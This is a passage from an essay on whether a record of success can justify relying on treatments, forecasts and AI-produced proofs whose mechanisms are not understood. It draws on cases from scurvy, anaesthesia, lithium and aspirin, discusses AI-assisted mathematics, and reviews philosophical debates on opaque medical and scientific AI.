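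Extremes are also difficult because a model is likely to underestimate a storm stronger than any in its training data. In a study published in 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones, those of category 3 to 5, from the training data of a model called FourCastNet. The model then consistently forecast category 5 storms as too weak, although it did well on ordinary weather. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

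Machine-learned models show the same weakness on real record-breaking weather. Also in 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another machine-learned model with ECMWF's physical model on heat, cold and wind that broke all previous records for a place. The physical model was more accurate on these events, though it was often worse on ordinary days. The machine-learned models underestimated how hot the heat records and how cold the cold records would be, and their errors grew as the weather went further beyond the old record. Physical models also contain parts that people have tuned to past weather, but their equations for the motion of air still apply when the weather breaks records.

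Because extreme events are rare, a model can miss nearly all of them and still have an excellent average score. ECMWF can limit the damage by keeping its physical model running and looking closely at any day when the two models disagree about an extreme event.

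## Looking for the explanation after acceptance

Knowing how a treatment works can help doctors see which changes in conditions matter, much as physical equations help forecasters in record-breaking weather. The Royal Navy weakened a working cure for scurvy because nobody knew which part of it made it work.

### Scurvy

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six remedies on 12 sailors with scurvy, a disease that often killed men on long voyages. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest, and one was fit for duty in six days. The navy began issuing lemon juice generally in 1795, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships. Many doctors thought the juice worked because of its acid.

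In the 1860s the British navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Limes are at least as sour, so the change seemed harmless. But fresh lime juice is only about a quarter as good at preventing scurvy, and suppliers let it stand in open tanks and pumped it through copper pipes, which destroyed much of the protection it did offer. Few people noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and most crews reached fresh food before they could fall ill. But polar explorers still got scurvy. It broke out on a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76 that had taken lime juice, and some doctors later decided that tainted tinned meat was the real cause of the disease.

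In 1907 two Norwegian scientists, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, discovered that guinea pigs can get scurvy. By 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London had used guinea pigs to compare the juices and found that preserved lime juice was nearly useless. Chemists did not identify vitamin C until 1932, 185 years after Lind's experiment. The navy could have chosen the right juice without knowing about the vitamin, because Chick's test measured a juice's strength without identifying the active substance. But as long as people believed that acid cured scurvy, they had no reason to test one sour fruit against another.

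### Anaesthetics and fat

Scientists began looking for the mechanism of anaesthesia within a year of Morton's demonstration. In 1847 Ernst von Bibra and Emil Harless proposed that ether dissolved fat out of the brain. Over the next 150 years scientists put forward at least 17 "unitary" theories, in which all anaesthetics work the same way. The physiologist Claude Bernard thought the drugs made the contents of nerve cells clot, and the chemist Linus Pauling thought they made water in the brain form tiny crystals.

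The most influential of these theories came from Hans Meyer in 1899 and Charles Overton in 1901. Working separately, they measured how much of each drug it took to anaesthetise tadpoles and how readily the drug dissolved in olive oil. The better a drug dissolved, the less of it they needed. This rule, the Meyer-Overton correlation, holds well for many gases used to anaesthetise people. Halothane is about 160 times as soluble in oil as nitrous oxide, and its MAC is about 140 times lower. Since the drugs had little else in common, scientists inferred that they act by dissolving in the fatty membrane around each nerve cell.

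Perkins-McVey (2026), in *The short (and messy) life of the protagon theory of anaesthesia*, disputes that this was the result of steady progress from Bibra and Harless's idea. In between, the theory had depended on protagon, which was thought to be a major chemical of the brain but later turned out to be a mixture.

Around 1950, Johnson and Flagler found that pressures of up to about 130 atmospheres could wake animals they had anaesthetised with alcohol. This seemed to support the membrane theory, because if anaesthetics loosen a membrane, squeezing it might undo the effect. In the 1970s, researchers showed that pressure does reverse the loosening in artificial membranes. But Chau explains in *New insights into the molecular mechanisms of general anaesthetics* (2010) that pressure does not reverse every anaesthetic, and that high-pressure helium makes animals overexcited even without a drug.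 The pressure may simply have been stimulating the animals while the alcohol sedated them.

In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb in London tested anaesthetics on luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. Their preparation contained no fat, yet a wide range of anaesthetics blocked the enzyme at about the same concentrations that anaesthetise animals. Luciferase plays no part in human consciousness, but the experiment showed that a protein could produce the Meyer-Overton correlation. A drug that dissolves well in oil also tends to fit well into a greasy pocket in a protein. For most of a century scientists had taken the correlation as evidence that anaesthetics act on fat, though it was equally compatible with their acting on protein.

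Better evidence that anaesthetics act on proteins came from molecules that exist in two mirror-image forms. The two forms dissolve equally well in fat, but they may fit a protein differently, as left and right hands fit the same glove differently. Chau describes an experiment on tadpoles in which one form of the anaesthetic etomidate was about 17 times as potent as the other, although both had the same effect on membranes. For isoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas, the difference in rats was only 53%. The membrane theory cannot easily explain either result, though some researchers still think anaesthetics act on proteins partly by changing the membrane around them.

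### The mutant mice

The GABA-A receptor, a protein on nerve cells, was the leading candidate. When the chemical GABA binds to it, the cell becomes less likely to fire, and many anaesthetics strengthen this effect. But the drugs affect many other proteins too, so this alone doesn't show that they cause anaesthesia through the receptor. A stronger test is to alter the receptor so that a drug no longer affects it, then see whether the drug still causes anaesthesia.

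Researchers in Zurich did this by breeding mice with a single changed amino acid in the beta-3 part of the receptor. Zeller, Arras and colleagues (2007), in *Mapping the contribution of β3-containing GABAA receptors*, gave these mice and ordinary ones the same dose of etomidate. In one strain, the ordinary mice stopped pulling back a pinched foot for about seven minutes, but the mutants never stopped. Propofol also failed to suppress this reflex in the mutants. The mutants responded normally to another anaesthetic, alphaxalone, so they were not harder to anaesthetise in general.

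These results tied the immobilising effect of two drugs to one kind of receptor about as firmly as any experiment could, but they did not explain anaesthesia as a whole. The mutants still lost the ability to turn over when placed on their backs, though for about half as long after etomidate. Isoflurane and two similar gases also still stopped the mutants moving, at doses only 16% to 24% higher than animals without the mutation needed.

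Propofol also still made the mutant mice forget. Zeller and colleagues conclude that this effect does not depend on beta-3 receptors at all. That is a little too strong, because the difference between the two kinds of mice narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067).

### What remains unexplained about anaesthesia

Textbooks often call propofol "GABAergic", meaning that it acts mainly through GABA receptors. Kale, Goldstein and Pandit (2026), in *Are "GABAergic" Agents Really So Selective for GABA?*, checked this against 310 laboratory studies. Propofol reached half its maximum effect at 3.1 micromoles per litre on one type of nicotinic receptor, 4.2 on HCN1 (a channel that helps control how easily a nerve cell fires) and 5.4 on the most common GABA-A receptor. Most other anaesthetics also acted on many targets at similar concentrations.

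Kale and colleagues infer that anaesthetics work through many targets at once. One of their better arguments is that drugs with a single target tend to be poor anaesthetics. Ketamine acts mainly on the NMDA receptor, but a more selective drug for the same receptor does not anaesthetise rodents. They also point out that halothane and isoflurane interfere with each other at the potassium channel TASK. If anaesthesia depended mainly on TASK, a mixture of the two gases should be weaker than the sum of their separate effects, but it equals that sum.

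The ranking of propofol's targets is less informative, because the concentrations differ by less than a factor of two and come from different laboratories. Kale and colleagues also accept that a small effect on one target may matter more than a large effect on another. The mutant mice illustrate this, since the GABA-A receptor ranked only third but was essential for propofol to stop the mice moving.

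Nobody has yet explained how changes in these proteins make a person unconscious. Kordas notes that anaesthesia usually does not stop brain activity. Nerve cells may keep firing and responding to sounds or touch while communication between regions breaks down. A full explanation would have to identify which of these changes ends experience, which is hard to determine when patients cannot respond or remember.

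So far this research has had little effect on how patients are anaesthetised. Anaesthetists still set the dose of gases with MAC, which came before the protein theory, and chemists at the British company ICI found propofol in the 1970s by testing compounds on animals. Zeller and colleagues hoped that their work would lead to drugs that act on fewer receptors and have fewer side effects. That may still happen, but if Kale and colleagues are right, a drug that acts on too few receptors will not produce anaesthesia.

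### Lithium's candidate enzymes

Lithium researchers have too many plausible targets, which is the opposite of the early anaesthetists' problem. Belmaker, who has worked on several of the theories, observes that in every period lithium turned out to affect whatever system was then fashionable. In the 1960s and 1970s that was the chemical messengers between nerve cells, later it was the signals inside the cells, and then it was the activity of genes. Lithium acts at concentrations about a million times higher than most psychiatric drugs do, so it is not surprising that it disturbs many chemical processes at once.

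Two enzymes have attracted the most attention. Nerve cells use a substance called inositol to pass on some signals, and they recycle it with the enzyme inositol monophosphatase, which lithium blocks. The busiest cells should run short of inositol first, which would explain why lithium calms an overactive brain and has much less effect on a healthy one. Lithium reaches half of its full effect on the enzyme at about 0.8 millimoles per litre, within the range of 0.6 to 1.2 that *Effects of the potential lithium-mimetic, ebselen, on brain neurochemistry* gives for treatment.

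The other candidate is GSK-3, an enzyme that helps control cell growth and survival. Lithium blocks it too, but the concentration usually cited for this is about 2.1 millimoles per litre, which would poison many patients. GSK-3 is therefore a less convincing explanation, although partial inhibition at lower concentrations might still matter.

A drug that blocked only the right enzyme might have lithium's benefits without its dangers. Researchers in Oxford searched for one among compounds already considered safe for people. They found that ebselen, which others had tested for stroke and hearing loss, blocks inositol monophosphatase. Ebselen also lowered inositol in the brains of healthy volunteers.

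Sharpley, Williams and colleagues (2020) then tested ebselen in people with mania or hypomania, a milder form. They randomly assigned 68 patients to ebselen or a placebo for three weeks, on top of their usual drugs, and 60 started treatment. At the end, patients on ebselen scored 1.7 points better than those on the placebo on a 60-point symptom scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result was compatible with anything from a benefit of 5.3 points to a harm of 1.9.

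Sharpley and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of six points, so its result is evidence against an effect that large. They found a bigger difference when they left out patients taking valproate, which may act on the same system, but they made this comparison after they knew the results. The trial does not refute the inositol theory, however, because about nine in ten patients were already taking antipsychotics and many had begun to improve before they joined. Nobody took lithium, so the trial cannot show whether it would have done any better under these conditions.

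Animal experiments have not settled the matter either. One group found that ebselen reproduced several of lithium's effects in mice. Belmaker's laboratory found that it did not do so in other tests, and he thinks this undermines decades of work on inositol. No mouse test reliably measures mania, so neither result should count for much.

Belmaker also argues that if one of the older theories had been right, it should have led to a new drug by now. This is weak evidence, because chemists have not managed to make a GSK-3 inhibitor that acts selectively in the brain and is suitable for patients, so nobody has been able to test the GSK-3 theory properly.

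*The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) reviews evidence that lithium also affects the immune system, daily rhythms, mitochondria (which supply cells with energy) and the ends of chromosomes. A genetic study of 2,563 patients found only one region of the genome associated with how well they responded to the drug. Doctors still have no laboratory test for who will benefit.

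Meanwhile, psychiatrists in Japan and Germany found alternatives to lithium with little theory to guide them. They tried the epilepsy drugs carbamazepine and valproate in manic-depressive illness, and both helped. Belmaker therefore suggests spending less on research into lithium's mechanism and more on comparing treatments and predicting who responds to which. That is probably better value for patients over the next few years. But in 1970 a sceptic could have made much the same argument against studying the mechanism of aspirin, which had been on sale for 71 years without a good explanation.

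### When aspirin was explained

In 1971 John Vane, a pharmacologist in London, found that aspirin and two similar drugs stopped ground-up guinea-pig lungs from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. The discovery won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 1982, but Zittrain dates the explanation of aspirin to 1995. Both 1971 and 1995 are defensible dates because scientists explained different parts of how aspirin works at different times.

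| Year | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| 1971 | Aspirin stops tissue from making prostaglandins (Vane) |
| 1975 | It does so by attaching a small piece of itself, an acetyl group, to the enzyme that makes them |
| 1991 | There are two forms of this enzyme, now called COX-1 and COX-2 |
| 1995 | X-ray images show that the attached piece blocks the channel through which the enzyme takes in its raw material |

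The 1971 finding is enough for someone who wants to know why aspirin relieves a headache, but a chemist designing a similar drug would want the 1995 images. Aspirin may also work in ways that neither explains, because salicylate, which the body makes from aspirin, reduces inflammation about as well as aspirin does but barely blocks the purified enzyme.

The 1975 discovery had practical value because it explained why a small daily dose of aspirin is enough to reduce clotting, even though the drug leaves the blood within hours. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a blood clot, use COX-1 to make a substance that helps them stick together. Aspirin permanently disables the enzyme, and platelets cannot make more of it, so each one stays affected for the rest of its roughly ten-day life.

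Doctors had tried aspirin against heart attacks before they had this explanation. Lawrence Craven, a family doctor in California, noticed in the 1940s that patients who chewed aspirin gum after tonsil operations bled more, and he began giving aspirin to men to prevent heart attacks. His reports had no comparison group, and few people took them seriously. Convincing evidence came from trials such as ISIS-2 in 1988, which enrolled 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. In the five weeks after treatment began, 9.4% of those given aspirin died of heart or circulatory problems, compared with 11.8% of those given a placebo. Knowing the mechanism helped researchers choose a low dose, but they still needed the trial to find out whether that dose saved lives.

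### Rofecoxib

Aspirin and similar painkillers can cause bleeding ulcers. Researchers had a good explanation once they discovered the two forms of the enzyme. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, whereas inflamed tissue makes large amounts of COX-2. A drug that blocked only COX-2 should therefore relieve pain and spare the stomach. The American company Merck developed rofecoxib on this principle and began selling it as Vioxx in 1999.

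The prediction about the stomach was right. The VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with the older painkiller naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib cut ulcers, bleeding and similar problems from 4.5 to 2.1 per 100 patients a year. But 20 people taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four taking naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. To explain the difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

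A trial against a placebo could separate the two explanations. Merck's APPROVe trial tested whether rofecoxib kept bowel growths from coming back. Among 1,287 patients taking the drug, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or other serious clotting problem, compared with 26 of 1,299 on the placebo. Adjusted for time in the trial, the yearly rates were 1.50% and 0.78%, or roughly one extra case for every 140 people treated for a year. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken it.

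Some scientists already had evidence that the theory behind rofecoxib was incomplete. In 1976 Vane's group had discovered prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and stops platelets from sticking together. In 1999 Garret FitzGerald and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania reported that drugs of this type reduced the body's production of prostacyclin but did not reduce the clotting substance from platelets. This imbalance could make clots more likely and is now the leading explanation for the heart attacks.

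Doctors could therefore have recognized the danger earlier if they had understood the mechanism better, as the navy could have if it had known about vitamin C. But in 1999 nobody could calculate from the chemistry whether losing prostacyclin would cause many heart attacks or hardly any. The known mechanism gave good reasons to expect a benefit and to suspect a harm, but only trials could show how large each was.

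### Thurston on understanding

A mathematician who looks for a better proof of an established theorem usually doesn't doubt that the theorem is true, and doesn't expect the new proof to make anyone safer. *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, a 1994 essay by the geometer William Thurston, is the classic account of what such work is for. Thurston wrote that mathematicians should judge their success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly" (quoted in Tao, 2026, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*). He thought the dispute over the four colour theorem had less to do with doubts about the computer than with a wish to understand why the theorem was true.

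Thurston had learned this partly from his own mistakes. In the 1970s he solved many problems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians left the subject. His papers proved the results but did not make his thinking easy to follow, and students heard there was nothing left to do. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his methods, and many people joined in. A correct theorem can therefore slow a subject down if nobody else understands it.

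### Tao's five stages

In an essay based on a public lecture in July 2026, Terence Tao says he thinks AI makes Thurston's point more urgent. When people solved problems by hand, they normally understood something new along the way, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable measure of progress. An AI system can produce a solution that nobody understands. Tao therefore divides problem-solving into five stages.

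| Stage | What mathematicians have at the end of it |
|---|---|
| Generation | A proof, which may be wrong |
| Verification | A correct proof, which perhaps nobody understands |
| Exposition | An account that other specialists can follow |
| Digestion and acceptance | Ideas that they use in their own work |
| Canonicalization | A standard version that students learn |

Canonicalization is the slowest stage. Mathematicians state the result in its most natural form, connect it to related results and find "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this stage the most valuable. He argues that many applications become possible only after it, and that AI systems learned from the textbooks it produced.

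AI has sped up the generation and verification of proofs more than the later stages, so Tao expects unread proofs to pile up. AI systems can write explanations too, but he finds that they often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new idea. Even a polished explanation can be unhelpful, because an AI system may leave out the signs human authors give of where the difficulty is, such as apologising for an awkward step or stating a lemma with unusual care.

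Tao proposes that authors publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. This is a good rule for journals, whose referees have little time, but it would do more harm than good if it applied to every release of a result. Alpöge says he fell well behind Claude in the last part of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. If he had waited until he could explain everything, nobody else could have started on the explanation, and users of Miller's test for primes would still lack their guarantee.

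### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. Some of these maps can be reversed near every point, meaning that someone who knows roughly where they started can work out the exact starting point from the result. The conjecture was that any such map can also be reversed from the result alone. In the summer of 2026, the AI model Fable found a map of three variables that can't be. The same example works for any larger number of variables, because the extra ones can be left unchanged, but it does not settle the case of two variables.

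Checking the counterexample takes only algebra. A reader calculates one expression, the Jacobian determinant, to confirm that the map can be reversed near every point, then checks that the map sends two different points to the same result. The proof is fully surveyable, but Weinreich (2026) points out in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that it is much harder to see where the map came from.

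On his blog, Tao published what he called a digestion of the counterexample. Weinreich, who wants mathematicians to stop using AI altogether, objects that by Tao's account the post reported thoughts that an AI system had generated. He compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who may win a game but is only relaying their moves.

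People can come to understand an idea they got from somebody else, as students do, so the comparison would be fair only if Tao had passed on text he could not follow. The novice could not explain the moves or play on alone. Mathematicians can test an explanation similarly, by asking whether its readers can use it to answer new questions. Weinreich is more convincing when he argues that people understand best what they have written up themselves. If he is right, mathematicians who let AI write their explanations may learn less, even if the explanations are correct.

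### Work on the Riemann proof

Alpöge's proof went through the first two of Tao's stages almost at once, since several kernels had accepted it within a day. People then turned to exposition. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists the main efforts up to the end of November. Rubinstein published a 265-page account, which Claude and two other AI systems wrote under his direction, and then a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page version in much the same way. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the argument that links each part to the Lean code.

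A specialist who reads 20 pages a day could finish Rubinstein's account in under three weeks. However, no kernel has checked the English text, so it could misdescribe a correct proof. Adriazola addresses this by stating which steps his version still takes on trust. Kevin Buzzard said in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", and a readable summary will not necessarily change that, because a reader may follow every step of an argument without seeing why it works.

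For a few days Masullo's manuscript seemed to be a more readable proof of the same theorem. According to McBurnett, about 90 people and their AI agents have since translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that are false as printed. More seriously, they showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. Unless Masullo can prove that step another way, his manuscript does not explain why the hypothesis is true, although parts of it may still be useful.

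There are early signs that others can use Alpöge's method. Within ten days the company Axiom had extended it to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though its result still assumes three published theorems. Mathematicians often judge an idea by whether it works on a new problem, and Alpöge's did. But Axiom also relied heavily on AI, so the extension is better evidence that the method is general than that any person understands it. Alpöge sees the proof's difficulty as a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts.

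## Whether a record of success can stand in for reasons

Psychiatrists relied on lithium, and mathematicians on the four colour theorem, because they had good evidence that these results held, even though they didn't know why. Some philosophers think such evidence is enough. Others think somebody must also have reasons, meaning an account of why the result holds that people can examine and criticise. Most of these philosophers now argue about AI, but the two positions developed earlier, in debates over the causes of disease and over computer proofs.

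### Whether to demand a mechanism

In 1965 the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, gave a lecture on how to tell whether one thing causes another or merely accompanies it. He listed nine things to consider, such as how strong the association is and whether other researchers have found it. One was biological plausibility, which he thought helpful but called a feature "we cannot demand", because what seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time. For example, lice spread typhus, but he recalled a nineteenth-century writer who thought it ridiculous for a ship's passenger to blame the disease on the vermin on other people's bodies.

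In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that to establish a cause, medical researchers normally need evidence both that a treatment makes a difference to how patients do and that a mechanism links the treatment to the outcome. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. Patients who take a drug may do better only because they were healthier to begin with, and a known mechanism makes this less likely. But a mechanism may be too weak to matter, or the drug may do something else that outweighs it, as the heart drugs in the CAST trial probably did.

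Critics such as Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, reply that doctors have rightly accepted many treatments without knowing their mechanism. Defenders answer that researchers need only establish that some mechanism exists, not what it is. This makes the thesis consistent with accepting lithium, but it then requires very little beyond a large randomised trial. Such a trial rules out most of the ways a treatment could appear to work without affecting anyone, so it is itself good evidence that a mechanism exists.

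The weaker demand still matters when people have strong grounds to think that no mechanism could exist. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici, an Israeli doctor, published a trial of prayer for 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996. He divided them at random into two groups, and in 2000 someone prayed for one of the groups. Their fevers and hospital stays had been shorter than the other group's. Leibovici did not believe that prayer had changed the past, and hardly anyone else did.

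The sceptics could doubt the effect without ignoring the evidence. The difference in hospital stays would arise by chance in about one in 100 such trials, so the result could make the effect at most about 100 times as likely as it was before. Someone who had put the effect's probability at one in a billion should then put it at no more than one in 10 million.

This justifies rejecting a result that conflicts with very well-established knowledge, but not one that merely lacks an explanation. Nobody knows how lithium calms mania, but nothing in chemistry or biology suggests that a salt in the blood could not affect the brain. Bradford Hill made a similar distinction when he listed coherence separately from plausibility. He thought a causal claim should not seriously conflict with known facts. But people can be wrong about what they think they know, and Semmelweis's opponents thought he was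 contradicting established medicine.

### London and Chan on medical AI

Some doctors and ethicists wanted hospitals to prefer AI programs that people can understand, even if those programs made more mistakes. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London replied that medicine already depends on treatments nobody can explain, such as lithium, and that theories about disease are often less reliable than the trials that test them. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, believing this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed they were wrong. London called a blanket preference for understandable programs "a lethal prejudice" unless they have some benefit that makes up for their extra mistakes.

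London proposes that regulators limit each program doctors use, however accurate, to the tasks on which it has done well in tests, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

His argument is least convincing on a well-known example. In the 1990s American researchers trained several programs to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but they decided it was too dangerous to use because asthma looked protective in the data. Patients with asthma died less often only because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home might have killed some patients with asthma.

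London answers that the prediction was correct and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care. That is true, but he leaves out how the researchers found the problem. They had also trained a simpler program that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. No test of the network's accuracy would have warned them, because the network was accurate on this point. A trial in which the network decided whom to admit might have exposed the danger, but only after patients were harmed.

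Berman Chan, a philosopher at Lanzhou University, argued in 2023 that lithium is a poor comparison. A doctor who prescribes lithium cannot say how it works but can say why this patient should take it, for example because similar patients did well on it in trials. A doctor who follows an opaque program does not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. Chan thinks doctors owe patients this explanation out of respect, and because patients whose questions get answers are more likely to keep to their treatment. He would let doctors follow an opaque program only if they could confirm its advice independently, or if the patient was so ill that there was little to lose.

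Chan is right that not knowing why a treatment works is different from not knowing why someone chose it for a particular patient. But doctors can still give patients a reason to follow the program's recommendation if researchers test the program as they would test a drug. Suppose they randomly assign patients to receive either what the program recommends or what their own doctor would have chosen, and more of the program's patients recover. A doctor could then tell a new patient how people of the same age with the same illness had done when their doctors followed the program, which is the kind of reason Chan accepts for prescribing lithium.

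His exception for very ill patients also makes his view closer to London's than he suggests. If a large enough benefit can outweigh the loss of an explanation, they disagree mainly about how large the benefit has to be. Patients are probably the best people to decide that.

### Durán's reliabilism

Much of the philosophical case for relying on performance comes from Juan Durán, who calls his view computational reliabilism. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) argues that people are justified in believing a program's output if the program is reliable, whether or not anyone can follow its calculations. A program is reliable in his sense if it would usually be right across an appropriate range of cases, which is more than having been right so far. He looks for evidence of reliability in the program's technical performance, how well its builders drew on existing science, and whether its results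 survive criticism from other scientists.

Durán does not think a good score is enough. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a neural network to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 730 showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. Given one random photograph from each group, the network would score the criminal higher about 95% of the time. Durán takes this to mean that it classified 95% of the photographs correctly, which is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang trained the network on randomly shuffled labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which was good evidence that the network trained on the true labels had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

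Durán concludes that no level of accuracy could justify calling someone a criminal because of his face, since the network has no connection with what researchers know about crime. A simpler objection, which requires no theory of crime, is that the photographs of criminals came from the police and the others came from the internet. The network could have scored well by using differences in clothing or expression between the two sources, and more photographs from the same sources would not have revealed this. A fairer test would have taken both groups of photographs from one source.

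This network's record may have been for a different task, so the example doesn't show that a record of success is insufficient. It does show that somebody has to know enough to ask where the photographs came from. People who rely on a record still need reasons, but those reasons can be about the test rather than how the program works.

The kind of error a program makes also matters, not just how often it is wrong. *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (Rathkopf 2025) discusses errors that look plausible, which are common in generative AI. If two programs are each wrong once in 100 times, the one whose errors look absurd is much safer, because its users will catch most of them. Durán's framework can accommodate this point, but he admits that he cannot say how much weight each kind of evidence should get or what to do when they conflict, so two people who accept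 his framework could still disagree about whether to use a particular program.

### Koskinen and Ortmann on accountability

Scientists cannot repeat all of one another's work, so they have to trust their colleagues to be careful and honest. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, follows other philosophers in distinguishing trust from reliance. A colleague who invents data betrays the people who trusted her, while a faulty thermometer can only disappoint the people who relied on it. A biologist who uses a microscope without understanding it is trusting its designers, who do understand it and can answer for it.

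Koskinen argues that this arrangement fails with neural networks because even their developers do not fully understand how the networks reach their results, so nobody can take full responsibility for those results or for any value judgments hidden in them. She objects that Durán's earlier work with Nico Formanek describes how scientists use such systems but does not address responsibility.

Jakob Ortmann offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample in *Of opaque oracles*. Nobody fully understands the network, but biologists have compelling evidence that it is reliable, and he thinks that is what matters. They still need to trust the people who tested it, so Ortmann has moved the trust from designers to testers without removing it. He and Koskinen agree that science needs accountable people but disagree about what those people have to know. Ortmann has the stronger argument for AlphaFold2, because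 in 2020 CASP's assessors could vouch for the predictions of group 427 before they knew who was in the group or how its program worked.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, argues that Koskinen's standard would also rule out human scientists, who do not fully understand how their own minds reach conclusions. He adds that parents are responsible for what a three-year-old does, although they often cannot explain it. The comparison with parents does not help much, because a parent who pays for a broken window takes responsibility for the damage but gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says.

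Koskinen had anticipated the comparison with scientists. She writes that a scientist can defend a claim with public reasons, which need not resemble the thinking that first led to it. A network's explanation of its output may be only a rough reconstruction of its calculation. Peters replies that scientists' reasons are often rationalisations too, but this misses her point, since an argument can be sound even if it is not what convinced the person who gives it.

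The results of a blind test are reasons that anyone can examine. They support a program's predictions in general, whereas a scientist's argument usually supports one particular claim. Someone who has only the test results cannot tell whether a particular prediction is inaccurate, except through a confidence score that researchers have also tested.

Koskinen's worry about values is harder to answer. A program that looks for tumours has to balance missing cancers against raising false alarms. Researchers can measure both kinds of error, and a hospital can then choose the balance it wants. But this is possible only for trade-offs that somebody has thought to measure.

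### Tymoczko and his critics

Mathematicians faced a similar problem with Appel and Haken's computer proof. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting it made mathematics partly empirical, because people's only reason to believe a crucial step was the evidence that computers work.

Tymoczko imagined a brilliant mathematician on Mars named Simon. At first other Martians check Simon's proofs and find them correct. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone to check, and the Martians accept these as well, writing "Simon says" where the missing steps should be. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form and is better justified only because people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

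The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, the computer had changed only the method of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that ordinary proofs depend on empirical beliefs too, since anyone who does a long calculation has to assume they made no mistakes. If a reader misjudges one step in 10,000, they have nearly a 10% chance of misjudging at least one step in a proof of 1,000 steps.

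Tymoczko therefore exaggerated how much had changed, but his story still points to an important difference between trusting a record and checking a proof. The Martians' only evidence for Simon's latest proof is his earlier successes, much as Hardy had to judge Ramanujan's strangest formulas partly by the ones he could check. A proof assistant checks the latest proof itself, so mathematicians need to rely only on the kernel's record, not on that of whoever wrote the proof.

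### De Toffoli and Duede on intelligible proofs

Philosophers who ask for reasons in mathematics often want more than a correct proof. After Alpöge's release, De Toffoli and Duede pointed out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have traditionally contained ideas that mathematicians could grasp and pass on. A person can in principle check such a proof without relying on anyone's testimony. De Toffoli and Duede think proofs have needed to be intelligible and shareable to justify mathematical beliefs.

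That was true for most of history because people had no other way to check a proof, but it may no longer be true. Someone who runs a kernel on Alpöge's files doesn't have to take anyone's word for the result either, although they must trust the machine. De Toffoli and Duede themselves note that many people consider formal proofs the gold standard for certainty.

In 2024 Duede and another philosopher, Kevin Davey, argued that people can gain mathematical knowledge from an opaque AI system, even when nobody can survey its proofs, if a suitable proof checker accepts them. This is compatible with the later article if a proof should provide more than knowledge that the theorem is true. But then the triumph is empty only for people who wanted more than that knowledge.

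Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. Kempe's failed proof of the four colour theorem supports the claim that correctness isn't necessary, because it contained the plan that later mathematicians used to prove the theorem. But anyone who trusted the theorem in 1880 because of Kempe's argument was right by luck, so a proof can be valuable in this way without making its conclusion safe to rely on.

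It may be getting harder for one proof to provide both certainty and understanding. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI-generated and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* and reports that the two are more likely to differ when the proof is more complex. This finding fits mathematicians' complaints about proofs that seem "not written for humans", though an unfamiliar proof is not always harder to follow.

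### Duede on discovery and justification

Duede proposed a compromise for science in 2023, based on an old distinction between how people arrive at an idea and how they justify it. A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream if experiments support it. Duede argues that scientists can likewise treat an opaque network as a source of suggestions, which they then test by other means.

His best example is about knots. Mathematicians can describe a knot by its geometry, such as the volume of a certain space around it, or by its algebra, which yields a whole number called the signature. In 2021 researchers tested whether the two descriptions were connected by training a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, far more often than chance. They then found which measurements affected the predictions most and combined them into a new quantity,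 the slope.

Their first conjecture about the slope and the signature was false, but they corrected it and proved the new version. In that version, twice the signature differs from the slope by less than a constant times the volume, divided by the cube of another geometric measurement. The network does not appear in the proof, so its opacity does not matter. Koskinen accepts Duede's point about cases like this.

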